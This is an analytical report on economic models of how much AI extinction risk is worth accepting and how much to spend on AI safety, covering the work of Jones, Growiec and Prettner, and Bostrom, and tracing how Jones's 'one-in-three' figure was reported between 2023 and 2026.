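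Setting γ to 2 or 3 produces steadier answers, and Jones thinks a value above 1 is more sensible, but these values have an awkward implication for poor people. With γ at 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, which is negative for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. With γ at 3, the threshold is about $11,000. Since the utility of death is zero, the formula ranks such lives below death. Jones notes that American living standards are around 50 times those of the least developed countries, so a planner who applied this formula to the whole world would get absurd results for a great many people. He calibrated it to the average American, for whom it may work well enough.

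Houlden also reports a doubt from the economist Philip Trammell about the ceiling on utility when γ is above 1. New medicines and other products might let a rich person in the future live better than anyone could at any level of wealth today. If so, the ceiling would rise over time, and the models with a high γ would understate the benefits of AI.

### Whether to adopt the AI at all

In Jones's adoption model, the planner either never uses the AI or adopts it for good. Adoption carries a one-off chance of killing everyone at once. If humanity survives, births and deaths continue, consumption grows, and the planner discounts the future. The planner adopts the AI only if the chance of extinction is below the break-even hazard, 1 − U₀/U₁, where U₀ is welfare without the AI and U₁ is welfare with it if humanity survives.

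Without the AI, consumption grows at 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 100. Let r be the planner's discount rate, minus the birth rate, plus the death rate. Jones sets it to 2 percent in this baseline. Starting from today's consumption, his welfare formula with γ at 2 comes to

U = 7/r − 1/(r + g).

The term 7/r is what the future would be worth if everyone lived at the ceiling of utility from the start, and the other term is the shortfall from that ceiling. Without the AI, U is 350 − 25 = 325. With 10 percent growth, the shortfall shrinks to about 8, so U rises to about 342 and the cutoff is 4.9 percent. Even a singularity, which here means infinite consumption straight away, can only remove the rest of the shortfall, which raises U to 350 and the cutoff to 7.1 percent.

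Longer lives work on the other term. If AI also halves the death rate to 0.5 percent, r falls to 1.5 percent and 7/r jumps from 350 to 467. With 10 percent growth U is then 458, and the cutoff rises from 4.9 to 29 percent. Jones explains that mortality and existential risk are "in the same units". A gain in years of life doesn't lose value as people get richer, whereas a gain in consumption does. His cutoffs for the one-off risk are:

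| γ | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, mortality halved | Singularity, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When γ is 1 or less, the cutoff for a singularity is 100 percent, so any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable. Jones calls this result "unappealing" and takes it as a reason to prefer a higher γ.

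In the last two columns, the cutoff settles near 25 percent as γ rises, because extra consumption adds almost no value and the cutoff depends almost entirely on the gain in discounted years of life, 1 − 1.5/2. A later version of the model, which Houlden summarises, uses separate rates for how people discount their own future and how society discounts future generations. Its cutoff for a singularity is exactly 25 percent when life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years, people discount their own lives at 1 percent a year, and society does not discount future generations.

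The 25 percent depends heavily on that 1 percent rate. At a rate of 3 percent, the same arithmetic would give 12.5 percent, and at zero it would give 50 percent. In the 2023 version, Jones lowers the discount rate net of births from 1 percent to −0.45 percent, which gives the future more weight. For a singularity with γ at 2, the cutoff then falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if lives stay the same length, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If mortality halves, the cutoff rises from 30 to 91 percent.

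This last result arises partly because Jones's planner adds up the well-being of everyone alive, so when people live longer there are more of them to count. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* replaces this part of the calculation. It assumes that AI produces a singularity and raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year. If welfare is proportional to the number of people, the acceptable risk is 52 percent. If each additional person adds much less welfare than the one before, it can be as low as 8 percent. Economists have no agreed way to choose between these assumptions, because the choice depends on the value of creating people, which philosophers also dispute.

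Jones's models also take the risk as given. He acknowledges that spending on safety could lower it, and that it might be best to delay AI until the risk can fall no further. Houlden modelled AI that brings 30 percent growth and a six-month pause that cuts its yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. In most of his cases the pause made people slightly worse off, by up to about 0.4 percent of the value of the future, because it delayed the benefits. In the most favourable case it made them 3.27 percent better off. After the pause, the planner always ran the safer AI for longer.

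### Two kinds of percentage

The 35 percent cutoff for a γ of 1.01 is close to the one-in-three figure by coincidence and does not independently confirm it. If the yearly hazard were 0.5 percent instead of 1 percent, the one-in-three figure would rise to 50 percent, but the cutoff would stay at 35 percent because the adoption model has no yearly hazard. Jones says that the adoption model confirms what the running-time model showed, and it does confirm the general pattern, in which tolerance of risk falls sharply as γ rises.

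The 33 percent is also a risk that the planner actually runs, accumulated over 40 years of AI, while the 35 percent is the most the planner would accept. If the one-off danger were 2 percent, a planner with a 35 percent cutoff would adopt the AI and run a 2 percent risk. In the adoption model, making the AI safer therefore always reduces the danger to people once the planner has adopted it, but in the running-time model with log utility, it increases the total danger.

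Even Jones has combined two separate questions. In slides from August 2025, he describes a "one-time small chance that A.I. kills everyone" and asks what risk the audience would take. He gives 33 percent as the answer for log utility, but in the working paper that figure comes from the question of how long to run the AI.

### Is the paper falsely precise?

One participant in *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argued that Jones's mathematics only formalises a vague point that words could make just as well, and that too many of the coefficients are unknown or matters of opinion. The 33 percent figure depends on a hazard of 1 percent, a starting value of 6 and a γ of exactly 1, and the evidence doesn't establish any of these values. Jones could also have tested more of his assumptions. In the running-time model, he varies the hazard and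 γ but not the value of life or the growth rate.

He writes in his introduction that with log utility the models are "remarkably unconcerned with existential risk" and that gambles with a 1-in-3 chance of extinction can be worthwhile, but he doesn't mention the hazard rate there. In his table, a planner with log utility who faces a 2 percent hazard takes no risk. The introduction's claim is therefore stronger than the running-time model supports, which brings it close to what Romer called mathiness.

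The case for the paper rests on Jones's stated aim and caveats. He writes on the first page that his goal is not an exact answer, since the answer depends on parameters "that we cannot precisely quantify". He describes the log-utility results as "very sensitive" to the hazard and shows the 2 percent case beside the 1 percent case. The summary of his seminar by its host, Markus' Academy (2023), gives a similar warning about γ with the one-in-three figure. *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Jones is a senior fellow, reports his caution that none of the results are predictive or prescriptive.

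The model was also more useful than a verbal argument would have been, contrary to the forum critic's claim. Few people would have guessed that infinite consumption is worth barely more risk than 10 percent growth when γ is 2, or that halving mortality matters far more than either. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* concedes that growth rates after advanced AI may be unknowable, but defends the exercise because an explicit model lets people find the key uncertainties and reject approaches that are too sensitive to their inputs. The running-time model with log utility is a good candidate for rejection on those grounds, which readers can see only because Jones published the equations.

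The defence seems stronger for the paper as a whole, because Jones presents his percentages as conditional results and shows that doubling the hazard reverses the most striking one. The comparisons between cases are also more robust than the percentages. More wealth is a poor reason to gamble with extinction once γ is well above 1, and longer life is a better one, though how much better depends on discounting and on how one values additional people. The defence does not apply to the sentence in the introduction, which gives the one-in-three chance without the made-up 1 percent hazard that produced it.

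## How the one-in-three figure was reported and used, 2023 to 2026

Jones derived the one-in-three figure for a planner with log utility and an AI that brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly hazard. Over the next three years, people who repeated the figure each kept a different part of that description. By the summer of 2026, some readers were being told that Jones himself would accept a one-in-three chance of human extinction, although he had publicly denied it.

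### From a planner to "people"

The earliest public account was fairly careful. Jones presented his draft at the Princeton seminar on May 26, 2023, and Markus' Academy posted notes on it. According to the notes, a social planner with log utility would use AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction so that consumption could grow by a factor of 55, about as much as in the last 2,000 years. The notes also say that the planner may not use AI at all if the hazard is too high. But they don't give the hazard, so a reader couldn't tell how close the planner was to refusing. In Jones's equations, raising the yearly hazard from 1 percent to 1.67 percent is enough to make the planner refuse.

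Forum readers who discussed the paper also kept the log utility condition, and argued mostly about whether the assumptions made sense. One doubted that people work that way at all. Another explained what someone would have to assume to get the lowest cutoff in Jones's table, about 2 percent.

The wording changed in May 2024, when Stanford's business school published an article for general readers, which SIEPR also carries. The article sets out the assumptions more fully than the seminar notes do. It explains that the 10 percent growth rate comes from one of the most optimistic forecasts, that the danger is 1 percent a year, and that if this danger doubled, the best choice under log utility would be never to run the AI. But it does not mention the planner, and instead reports that Jones "found that people would accept a substantial chance" of AI ending humanity within 40 years.

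Jones had not surveyed anyone, although that wording could describe a survey. The article calls log utility "a common representation of consumer preferences", which understates the gap between the planner and the public. Economists can observe consumers saving, buying insurance and choosing between jobs, but they have never observed a choice between a 55-fold rise in income and the survival of the species.

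In the same article, Jones keeps the condition when he speaks for himself, attributing the willingness to take the gamble to "people with log preferences in the simple model". He also warns that the entrepreneurs who design AI may be readier to take such gambles if they tolerate more risk than the average person. On that reading, the one-in-three figure is a reason to ask who decides whether to take the gamble.

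### Jones's talks in 2025

Jones gave his own opinion of the figure in *AI and Economic Growth* (Jones 2025), a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco on September 2. He introduced the problem with a scene from the film *Oppenheimer* in which physicists calculate whether the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. He then asked how large a one-time risk of AI killing everyone you would take to raise growth from 2 to 10 percent a year. He called the calculation a toy model and said that with log utility the answer is one in three. He said he learned from this that his own preferences are nothing like log utility, because "there's no way" he would accept those odds.

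By then the account no longer included the yearly hazard. This omission did less harm than it might have, because the adoption model, which deals with a one-time danger, also has a cutoff of about a third when γ is close to 1. The answer therefore suits the question Jones put to his audience. His other answers differed more from the working paper. He gave cutoffs of 2 percent for a γ of 2 and half a percent for a γ of 3, where the paper has 4.9 and 1.9 percent. The audience still heard the main lesson, that tolerance of risk falls steeply as γ rises.

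Jones then qualified his refusal, saying that if AI also halved mortality, even someone with a γ of 3 would take a one-in-four chance of killing everyone. He had thought of himself as perhaps "a half a percent person", but judging by his own preferences, he might accept 25 percent. He added that nobody would want to run this risk if they could avoid it. Later he called for much more spending on AI safety and for a tax on the computer chips that train AI models. He suggested a tax of ten times rather than 10 percent, to slow development.

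In October he spoke to the Public Affairs Council, an American association for people who manage companies' relations with government. His slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones 2025), include the line "Log utility: Willing to take a 33% risk!" The line has no subject, so it could refer to the planner, the public or Jones. Below it, Jones wonders whether entrepreneurs are perhaps not very risk averse, and the next point gives a cutoff of 2 percent or less for a γ of 2 or 3. He then argues for safety spending and asks whether governments should tax AI chips. The slides omit his statement that he would refuse the gamble, so someone who found them online would see the 33 percent figure without it.

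Jones's work on safety spending was getting attention early in 2026. In January, Gilson (2026) wrote for Stanford's business school about his case for moving money from the AI race into safety research. SIEPR's *How much should we spend to avoid the A.I. apocalypse?* notes that The New York Times featured the same research. A journalist who looked up Jones that spring could easily have found him arguing for more caution.

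### June 2026: the move to Anthropic

In June 2026 Jones announced that he would take leave from Stanford to join the Anthropic Institute, a research centre inside Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Contropiano's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2026), a critical essay from the Italian left, reports that Anthropic announced the institute on March 11 under Jack Clark, one of the company's founders. It combined three internal teams, which stress-tested the company's models, studied their effects on society and measured their effects on the economy. Anton Korinek, another economist who has written about advanced AI, had already joined on leave from the University of Virginia.

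By June 25, Andrea Miotti had linked the appointment to Jones's earlier one-in-three figure. Miotti leads ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. His post, *Chad Jones, economist who'll be joining Anthropic* (Miotti 2026), contains only that description and a quotation from Jones. Jones writes there that under log utility it is "optimal" to accept a one-in-three risk of human extinction in exchange for a two-in-three chance of a 55-fold rise in living standards.

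Miotti kept the condition about log utility but took the sentence out of its original setting. In the working paper, readers can check the table of results and see how quickly the figure falls under other assumptions. The only context in his post is the new employer of the paper's author, so the sentence looks like a statement of what an Anthropic economist believes.

The press made that interpretation explicit. By June 27 the Russian gaming site PlayGround.ru had published an article headlined *Экономист Anthropic назвал "оптимальным" риск исчезновения человечества ради сверхразумного ИИ* ("Anthropic economist called the risk of humanity's disappearance 'optimal' for the sake of superintelligent AI"). The article credited the Financial Times with drawing attention to Jones's research. The headline doesn't mention that Jones had published the result more than two and a half years before he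 joined Anthropic.

Info San Pedro, an Argentine outlet that also cited the Financial Times, left out the words "with log utility" by starting its quotation at "It is optimal". Its report was otherwise one of the better ones, because it gave the 1 percent yearly hazard and described the calculation as a theoretical exercise, not a prediction. It also repeated the Financial Times's description of Jones as markedly optimistic about AI's potential. That description is fair but incomplete, since in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), slides for a Stanford reunion on May 1, he had set out two scenarios, one in which AI greatly accelerates growth and one in which it is "business as usual".

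On July 1 the Ukrainian outlet Focus published Kovalenko's (2026) Russian-language article *"Приемлемая" 33-процентная вероятность вымирания людей* ("An 'acceptable' 33 percent probability of human extinction"), based on a report by the technology site Futurism. Kovalenko kept "with log utility" in the quotation. She then told readers that Jones himself considers a 33 percent risk acceptable, although he had said the opposite in San Francisco ten months earlier.

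### What readers of each version would believe

| Version | Who accepts the risk | Log utility | Size of the danger | Results under other assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markus' Academy, 2023 | A planner | Stated | Not given | "Highly sensitive" to risk aversion |
| SIEPR, 2024 | "People" | Stated | 1% a year | No AI if the danger doubles |
| Jones, San Francisco, 2025 | "You" | Stated | One-time chance | 2% and 0.5% for higher γ |
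| Jones, Public Affairs Council, 2025 | Not specified | Stated | One-time chance | 2% or less for higher γ |
| Miotti, 2026 | Not specified | Stated | Not given | None |
| Info San Pedro, 2026 | Not specified | Missing | 1% a year | None |

The words "with log utility" remained in five of these six versions, but most readers haven't studied economics and couldn't tell from the phrase that another standard utility function reverses the conclusion.

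Whether the planner takes the gamble in Miotti's quotation depends on those words. On Jones's scale, a year of life today is worth 6. With log utility, a year of life after a 55-fold rise in consumption is worth 10. A two-thirds chance of 10 is worth about 6.7, which is more than 6, so the planner takes the gamble. With γ at 2, and the same danger and rise in consumption, the richer year is worth only 6.98. A two-thirds chance of it is worth about 4.7, so the planner refuses.

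The conclusion in Info San Pedro's version therefore does not follow from the numbers it gives. The version also treats the 40-year duration of the 1 percent hazard as part of the scenario, but in the model the planner chooses to run the AI for 40 years because of log utility.

None of the six versions in the table misreports the figure as a one-in-three chance that AI will kill everyone, an error that tolerable-risk figures seem to invite. Info San Pedro warned its readers against it. The more common mistake was to present a conditional result as someone's opinion, the public's in 2024 and Jones's in 2026. Readers who see the word "optimal" naturally want to know who thinks so, and after the news from Anthropic, Jones was an obvious candidate.

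A critic who wanted to know how much risk Jones would personally accept could have accurately quoted the San Francisco talk, in which he connected a 25 percent chance of extinction to his own preferences. Even though it assumes that AI halves mortality, that figure is nearly as alarming as 33 percent.

### Who used the figure, and for what

The history of the one-in-three figure so far gives little direct support to a common objection to models like this one, that they legitimise risk-taking by making a reckless gamble look rational. Jones, Miotti and the news outlets all used the figure, but none offered it as a reason to build AI faster. Jones used it to show how much depends on γ, and in his 2025 talks it was a step towards arguing for safety spending. Miotti used it to argue against the kind of AI development he campaigns to stop. The news outlets reported it as the striking detail in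 a story about an appointment.

These few public uses don't rule out that a developer, investor or official has relied on the figure, perhaps in a private meeting. The figure might also have an indirect effect, by making a 5 percent risk look modest in comparison. But the claim about legitimacy would be much stronger with an example of a developer citing the 33 percent to defend a product launch, or an official citing it to oppose a safety rule. Politicians used a study this way in the congressional hearings on cocaine policy, citing it by name to defend what they wanted to do.

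Such cases may be rare because a developer who told the public that a one-in-three chance of everyone dying was worth taking would probably lose the argument immediately. The figure is more useful to the developer's opponents, who can make their case just by repeating it.

Contropiano makes a different argument about legitimacy that doesn't depend on the figure. It says the company that builds the technology also produces the data on its effects and now employs the scholars who interpret that data, which it compares to a defendant hiring the judge. This conflict of interest cannot explain the one-in-three result, which Jones published long before Anthropic hired him, but it is a reasonable worry about his future work. The chip tax he proposed in San Francisco would raise costs for every company that trains large models, including Anthropic. One test of his independence will be whether he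 keeps arguing for the tax in public while he works there.

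## The same method used to argue for caution: spending at least 1 percent of GDP

Charles Jones used the same tools to argue for caution in a paper on spending to reduce AI's existential risk, first circulated in January 2025. He assumes that companies will develop advanced AI and estimates how much the United States should spend to make it safer. He concludes that most of the cases he tries would justify spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year, and the average across his simulations is above 8 percent. This is consistent with the one-in-three result, because a planner who would accept a gamble at certain odds would still pay to improve them.

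### The short argument

If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). If the danger falls within the next 20 years, that sum spread over the period is roughly 5 percent of GDP a year.

The argument counts only people alive today, so it appeals to safety advocates who want to persuade governments. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments cannot base policy on reasoning that would demand extreme sacrifices for future generations, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to guard against catastrophes.

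Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease that killed around 0.3 percent of those at risk, and many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. He concedes that nobody has shown that 4 percent was the right amount. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raised another difficulty in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (slides dated 2023, evidently a slip for 2025). In the pandemic, people could see both the deaths and the cost of preventing them, but it is unclear what a dollar spent on AI safety would buy.

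The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, so it is the most people should pay for complete safety. Whether they should spend anything depends on how much the money lowers the risk.

### From spending to safety

In the full model, the planner spends a share x of GDP every year for T years, and then humanity faces a single risk of extinction. Jones's formula for that risk can be written as

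δ(x) = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^(Tx)].

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the part of it that money could ever remove, and ξ is the fraction of that part that one full year's GDP would remove. The exponent Tx is total spending, measured in years of GDP. The planner weighs the consumption people give up now against a better chance of living out their lives. Jones sets γ at 2 and draws the other inputs evenly from these ranges:

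| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove (φ) | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Share of that removed by one year's GDP (ξ) | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives (T) | 10 | 5 to 20 |

In the baseline case, the planner spends 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Average spending over 10 million simulations is 8.1 percent of GDP. The planner spends at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent of the simulations. It spends nothing in 33.1 percent, mostly those where the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it. The overall average is therefore a poor guide to a typical case, and the average among simulations with any spending is about 12 percent.

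The ten million simulations calculate the consequences of the ranges in the table very exactly, but they provide no evidence for the ranges themselves. Jones has some basis for the range of risks. A survey of AI researchers gave a median of 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, and he deliberately went lower. Lashkari doubts the survey because its wording and the respondents' biases may have affected the answers. Jones's figure for the value of life comes from regulators. He cites no evidence for ξ. In a rougher version of the calculation, he assumes that 1 percent more spending would cut the risk by at least 0.01 percent of its level, and he prints that number with a question mark. His slides from August 2025 include the line "Incomplete so far: how effective is mitigation?"

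The answer depends heavily on this input. Solving Jones's equation with his other baseline values gives no spending when ξ is 15 percent, 1.7 percent of GDP when it is 16 percent, and 7.2 percent when it is 20 percent. Only the 7.2 percent figure is in his paper. Nobody knows whether spending a year's GDP would remove 15 or 20 percent of the removable risk from a technology that doesn't yet exist.

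### A problem with the arithmetic

The baseline result also seems to conflict with the paper's own valuation. Jones calculates that removing all the removable risk would be worth 60 percent of one year's GDP. Yet his planner spends 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years to remove two-thirds of it. The total, 158 percent of one year's GDP, is about four times what that reduction is worth.

The likely cause is a mismatch in the units of time. The formula for risk includes the effect of all ten years of spending, while the planner's utility seems to include the lost consumption of only one. Under Jones's approximate rule, the planner spends nothing if ξ × T × 0.6 is less than 1, where 0.6 is the value of removing the risk. At the baseline the product is 3, so the planner spends. If the planner also bears the cost in each of the T years, T cancels out and the product is 0.3. A year's GDP would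 then buy safety worth 0.3 of a year's GDP, so the planner would spend nothing.

With the cost counted this way, the planner spends nothing at the baseline. By a rough calculation, optimal spending is zero in about five-sixths of Jones's simulations instead of one-third. His August slides repeat the uncorrected step. Spending can still be justified, but the case now depends on a higher risk or more effective measures. With the other baseline values unchanged, the planner starts to spend once the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. At 5 percent, the lower of the two survey medians, the planner spends around 8 percent of GDP a year.

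The first few billion dollars might also achieve far more than the formula allows. Jones ended his August talk by asking for a smaller amount, $100 billion, or a third of 1 percent of GDP. With the lives of about 340 million Americans valued at $10 million each, $100 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least one in 34,000. Officials could at least ask people who know what safety research can do whether the money would lower the risk that much.

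### Tolerable risk from one in three to one in 100,000

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner also argue for more safety spending, but their model tolerates much less risk than Jones's. They start from AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people. Let p₁ be the probability that it arrives, p₂ that it then takes over the main decisions in society, p₃ that its goals conflict with human welfare, and p₄ that goals which were sound at first go wrong later and nobody can correct them. Then

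p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If each probability is one-half, p(doom) is 19 percent. Growiec and Prettner call their values for these probabilities illustrations, not predictions.

In the preferred case, γ is 1.5, the planner discounts the future at 3 percent a year, and AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent. The planner accepts a one-off extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent (misprinted in one passage as 0.0028 percent). If extinction is certain but delayed, the planner accepts AI only if humanity has at least 196 years left. The two results are nearly equivalent, because at a 3 percent discount rate everything after year 196 carries about 0.28 percent of the total weight. If the danger keeps growing with consumption, the planner never accepts AI.

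With γ at 2, the tolerable one-off risk falls to between 0.14 and 1.3 in 100,000, depending on growth and discounting. Summaries of the paper give it as below one in 100,000, which is true of most of these figures but not all. Jones's adoption model gives 4.9 percent for the same γ.

Most of this gap comes from the level of consumption at which life is no better than death in each model. Jones adjusts his utility function for every γ so that a year of life is always worth six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption. Their tables imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level, which suggests that they measured consumption in dollars and set subsistence at one dollar a year.

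With γ at 2, a person who consumes 47,000 times the subsistence level already has 99.998 percent of the highest possible utility. AI can add almost nothing to that, so hardly any risk is worth taking. A year of that person's life is worth about 47,000 years of consumption. Even in the preferred case, with γ at 1.5, it is worth about 430 years of consumption. That puts the remaining life of a 40-year-old at roughly $800 million, about 80 times the regulators' figure.

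The last row of the table below replaces this assumption with Jones's six years of consumption. That row and the 10 percent in the second row are recalculations that appear in neither paper.

| Model | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, how long to run AI (10% growth, 1% yearly hazard) | 33% | 8% | 4% |
| Jones, one-off risk (10% growth) | 35% (γ = 1.01) | 10% | 4.9% |
| Growiec and Prettner, one-off risk (30% growth, 3% discount rate) | 45% | 0.28% | 0.0012% |
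| The same, with Jones's value of life | 59% | 16% | 8% |

At γ = 2, changing the value of life raises the tolerable risk nearly 7,000-fold, even with the same assumptions about the AI. The two models then give similar answers.

Growiec and Prettner's choice has the advantage of not ranking poor people's lives below death, which Jones's formula does when γ is 2. But when γ is well above 1, a formula of this kind can't both match the risks Americans take for money and count the lives of the very poor as worth living, so Growiec and Prettner's model doesn't match those risks.

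### What a planner would pay for certainty

Growiec and Prettner's spending figures are even larger than Jones's. With γ at 1, which they regard as the conservative case, the planner would permanently give up 87.5 percent of each year's consumption to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. This result depends much less on the value of life, and the figure would still be about 80 percent if life were valued at Jones's six years of consumption. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because with consumption growing at 30 percent a year, people would return to their starting level in about seven years.

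These payments buy complete safety. Growiec and Prettner compare them with the small sums the world now spends on AI safety research and conclude that underinvestment is "colossal". This conclusion doesn't follow without an estimate of how much safety would improve with additional research, and their model has no equivalent of Jones's ξ.

Growiec and Prettner also say that the planner would pay at least 10 percent of consumption a year even on the low risk estimates of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who puts p(doom) below 0.01 percent. But their calculation uses a 1 percent chance of immediate doom and a 1 percent chance of later doom, and both apply only if AI has already taken over. In the scenario they match to LeCun, a takeover has only a 0.5 percent chance of happening. With their preferred growth and discount rates, the planner would pay about 25 percent of consumption once a takeover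 had occurred, but only around 0.1 percent after allowing for those odds. They leave this condition out when they state the result, which makes the case for safety look stronger.

### Who repeated the 1 percent, and how

In an October 2025 forum post, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a writer using the name Impatient_Longtermist reported that the United States should spend "between 1-8% of GDP" each year. ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.) The post compares this with global spending of just over $100 million and concludes that the country should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times more. In Jones's paper, 1 percent is a threshold that about two-thirds of the simulations reach, 8 percent is an average, and the lowest result is zero, so the two figures aren't the ends of a range. The post also equates 8 percent of GDP with $1.5 trillion, which is closer to 5 percent.

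The New York Times published a column on the paper that November, *An Economist Asked, How Much Should We Spend to Avoid the A.I. Apocalypse?* The reprint in the Indian outlet DT Next, *Future-proofing*, says that spending at least 1 percent of GDP was justified in "almost every scenario", but Jones had written "most", and the share in his simulations was 65 percent. The column did say that heavy spending would be a bad idea if the risk was low or mitigation hopeless. Stanford's notice of the column, *An economist asked, how much should we spend to avoid the A.I. apocalypse?*, refers to how much the government "would have to spend" to mitigate the threat, which treats an estimate of what safety might be worth as an estimate of what it would cost.

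Stanford's article of January 2026 was more careful. In it, Gilson reported that about a third of the simulations gave zero, and he explained why. He also quoted Jones, who said "I can't tell you exactly what the right number is" but added that it was far above current spending. An investment newsletter, *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, opened with a warning that it was describing a thought experiment, not empirical research.

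These writers were generally somewhat better at reporting a result's conditions than those who repeated the one-in-three figure in 2026. When they left out or changed a condition, the case for spending looked stronger. The column and Gilson's article both mentioned effectiveness, but neither told readers that Jones had no evidence for the values he used.

One commenter on the forum post objected that charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell save lives in poor countries for about $5,000 each, roughly 1/2,000 of the $10 million in Jones's argument. Impatient_Longtermist agreed, but replied that Jones used standard government values to convince policymakers. The post, written by an advocate of safety, had itself praised mainstream economics as a means of "both elucidation and legitimation".

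## Bostrom's 2026 timing model and the 97 percent threshold

Jones, and Growiec and Prettner, turn consumption into well-being and ask how much danger that well-being is worth. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, founding director of Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute, does a similar calculation in years of life. He asks when people should launch a superintelligence that might kill everyone but might also cure ageing. He measures outcomes in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which health economists use to compare treatments. A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year in poor health counts as less.

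Bostrom limits the question in two ways. First, he takes a person-affecting view and counts only the interests of people alive now. Second, he keeps to "mundane" considerations and sets aside subjects such as aliens, simulated worlds and the moral status of digital minds. The first limit surprised many readers because future generations had been central to his earlier work, including a 2013 claim about the enormous expected value of tiny reductions in existential risk.

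### How the 97 percent arises

In the simplest model, the choice is to launch now or never. Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left. After a successful launch they have 1,400, and a failed launch kills everyone at once. If x is the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1 percent. This is the break-even hazard from Jones's adoption model, with years in place of utility.

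Bostrom gets the 40-year figure by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding. The 1,400-year figure comes from the death rate of healthy people aged 20 to 25 in rich countries, which is 0.05 to 0.08 percent a year. If everyone's death rate stayed at 0.07 percent a year, people would live for 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400, though half would die within 970 years.

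Both inputs are rough, but the threshold hardly depends on their exact values. The two ends of the range of death rates give 2,000 and 1,250 years, and thresholds of 98 and 96.8 percent. What the threshold does depend on is the assumption that a successful launch ends ageing. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, Bostrom calculates, the threshold would be 33.3 percent. (The resemblance to Jones's one-in-three figure is a coincidence.)

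The 97 percent threshold also depends on giving distant years full weight. At Bostrom's medium discount rate of 3 percent a year, the 40 years count as about 18 years today in his formula, and the 1,400 years count as about 33. With the same assumptions about the AI, the threshold falls from 97 to 44 percent.

### When to launch if safety improves

People could also wait while researchers make AI safer. In Bostrom's timing model, the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year, but one person in 40 dies each year in the meantime. His solution amounts to a simple rule, which is to launch as soon as the risk has fallen to

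P* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is how fast safety work reduces the risk. P* is 97 percent only if r is zero, meaning that waiting does not make AI any safer. If the risk falls by 1 percent a year, P* is 69 percent; at 10 percent a year it is 19 percent, and at 50 percent a year it is 3.4 percent.

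The table below shows how long Bostrom's decision-maker would wait if the starting risk were 50 percent. The columns come from four of his tables, each of which adds an assumption to the one before. The last adds diminishing returns, so an extra decade is worth less to someone who already expects to live for centuries.

| Yearly fall in risk | Years of life only | With a 3% discount rate | Life after launch also twice as good | Also diminishing returns |
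|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Never launch | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 0.1% | Launch at once | 142.3 years | Launch at once | 1.9 years |
| 1% | Launch at once | 29.1 years | Launch at once | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

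When safety improves by 10 percent a year or more, the assumptions about value make little difference, and the decision-maker always waits between one and a half and about eleven years. When safety improves slowly, the same assumptions can change the decision from launching at once to never launching. Bostrom concludes that his robustness checks don't overturn the basic result and that discounting rarely produces very long delays. That is true of the lower half of the table, but over his full grid of 49 combinations of risk and progress, the 3 percent discount rate raises the number of combinations with a wait of more than 50 years, or no launch at all, from two to eleven.

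Diminishing returns have a smaller effect because Bostrom uses a mild version. He sets the curvature at 0.26, a typical value in health economics. (This γ applies to years of life and is unrelated to the γ for consumption in Jones's model.) Someone with that curvature would want at least a 60 percent chance of winning before accepting a gamble between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. On its own, this curvature lowers the threshold for the launch-or-never choice only from 97 to 93 percent.

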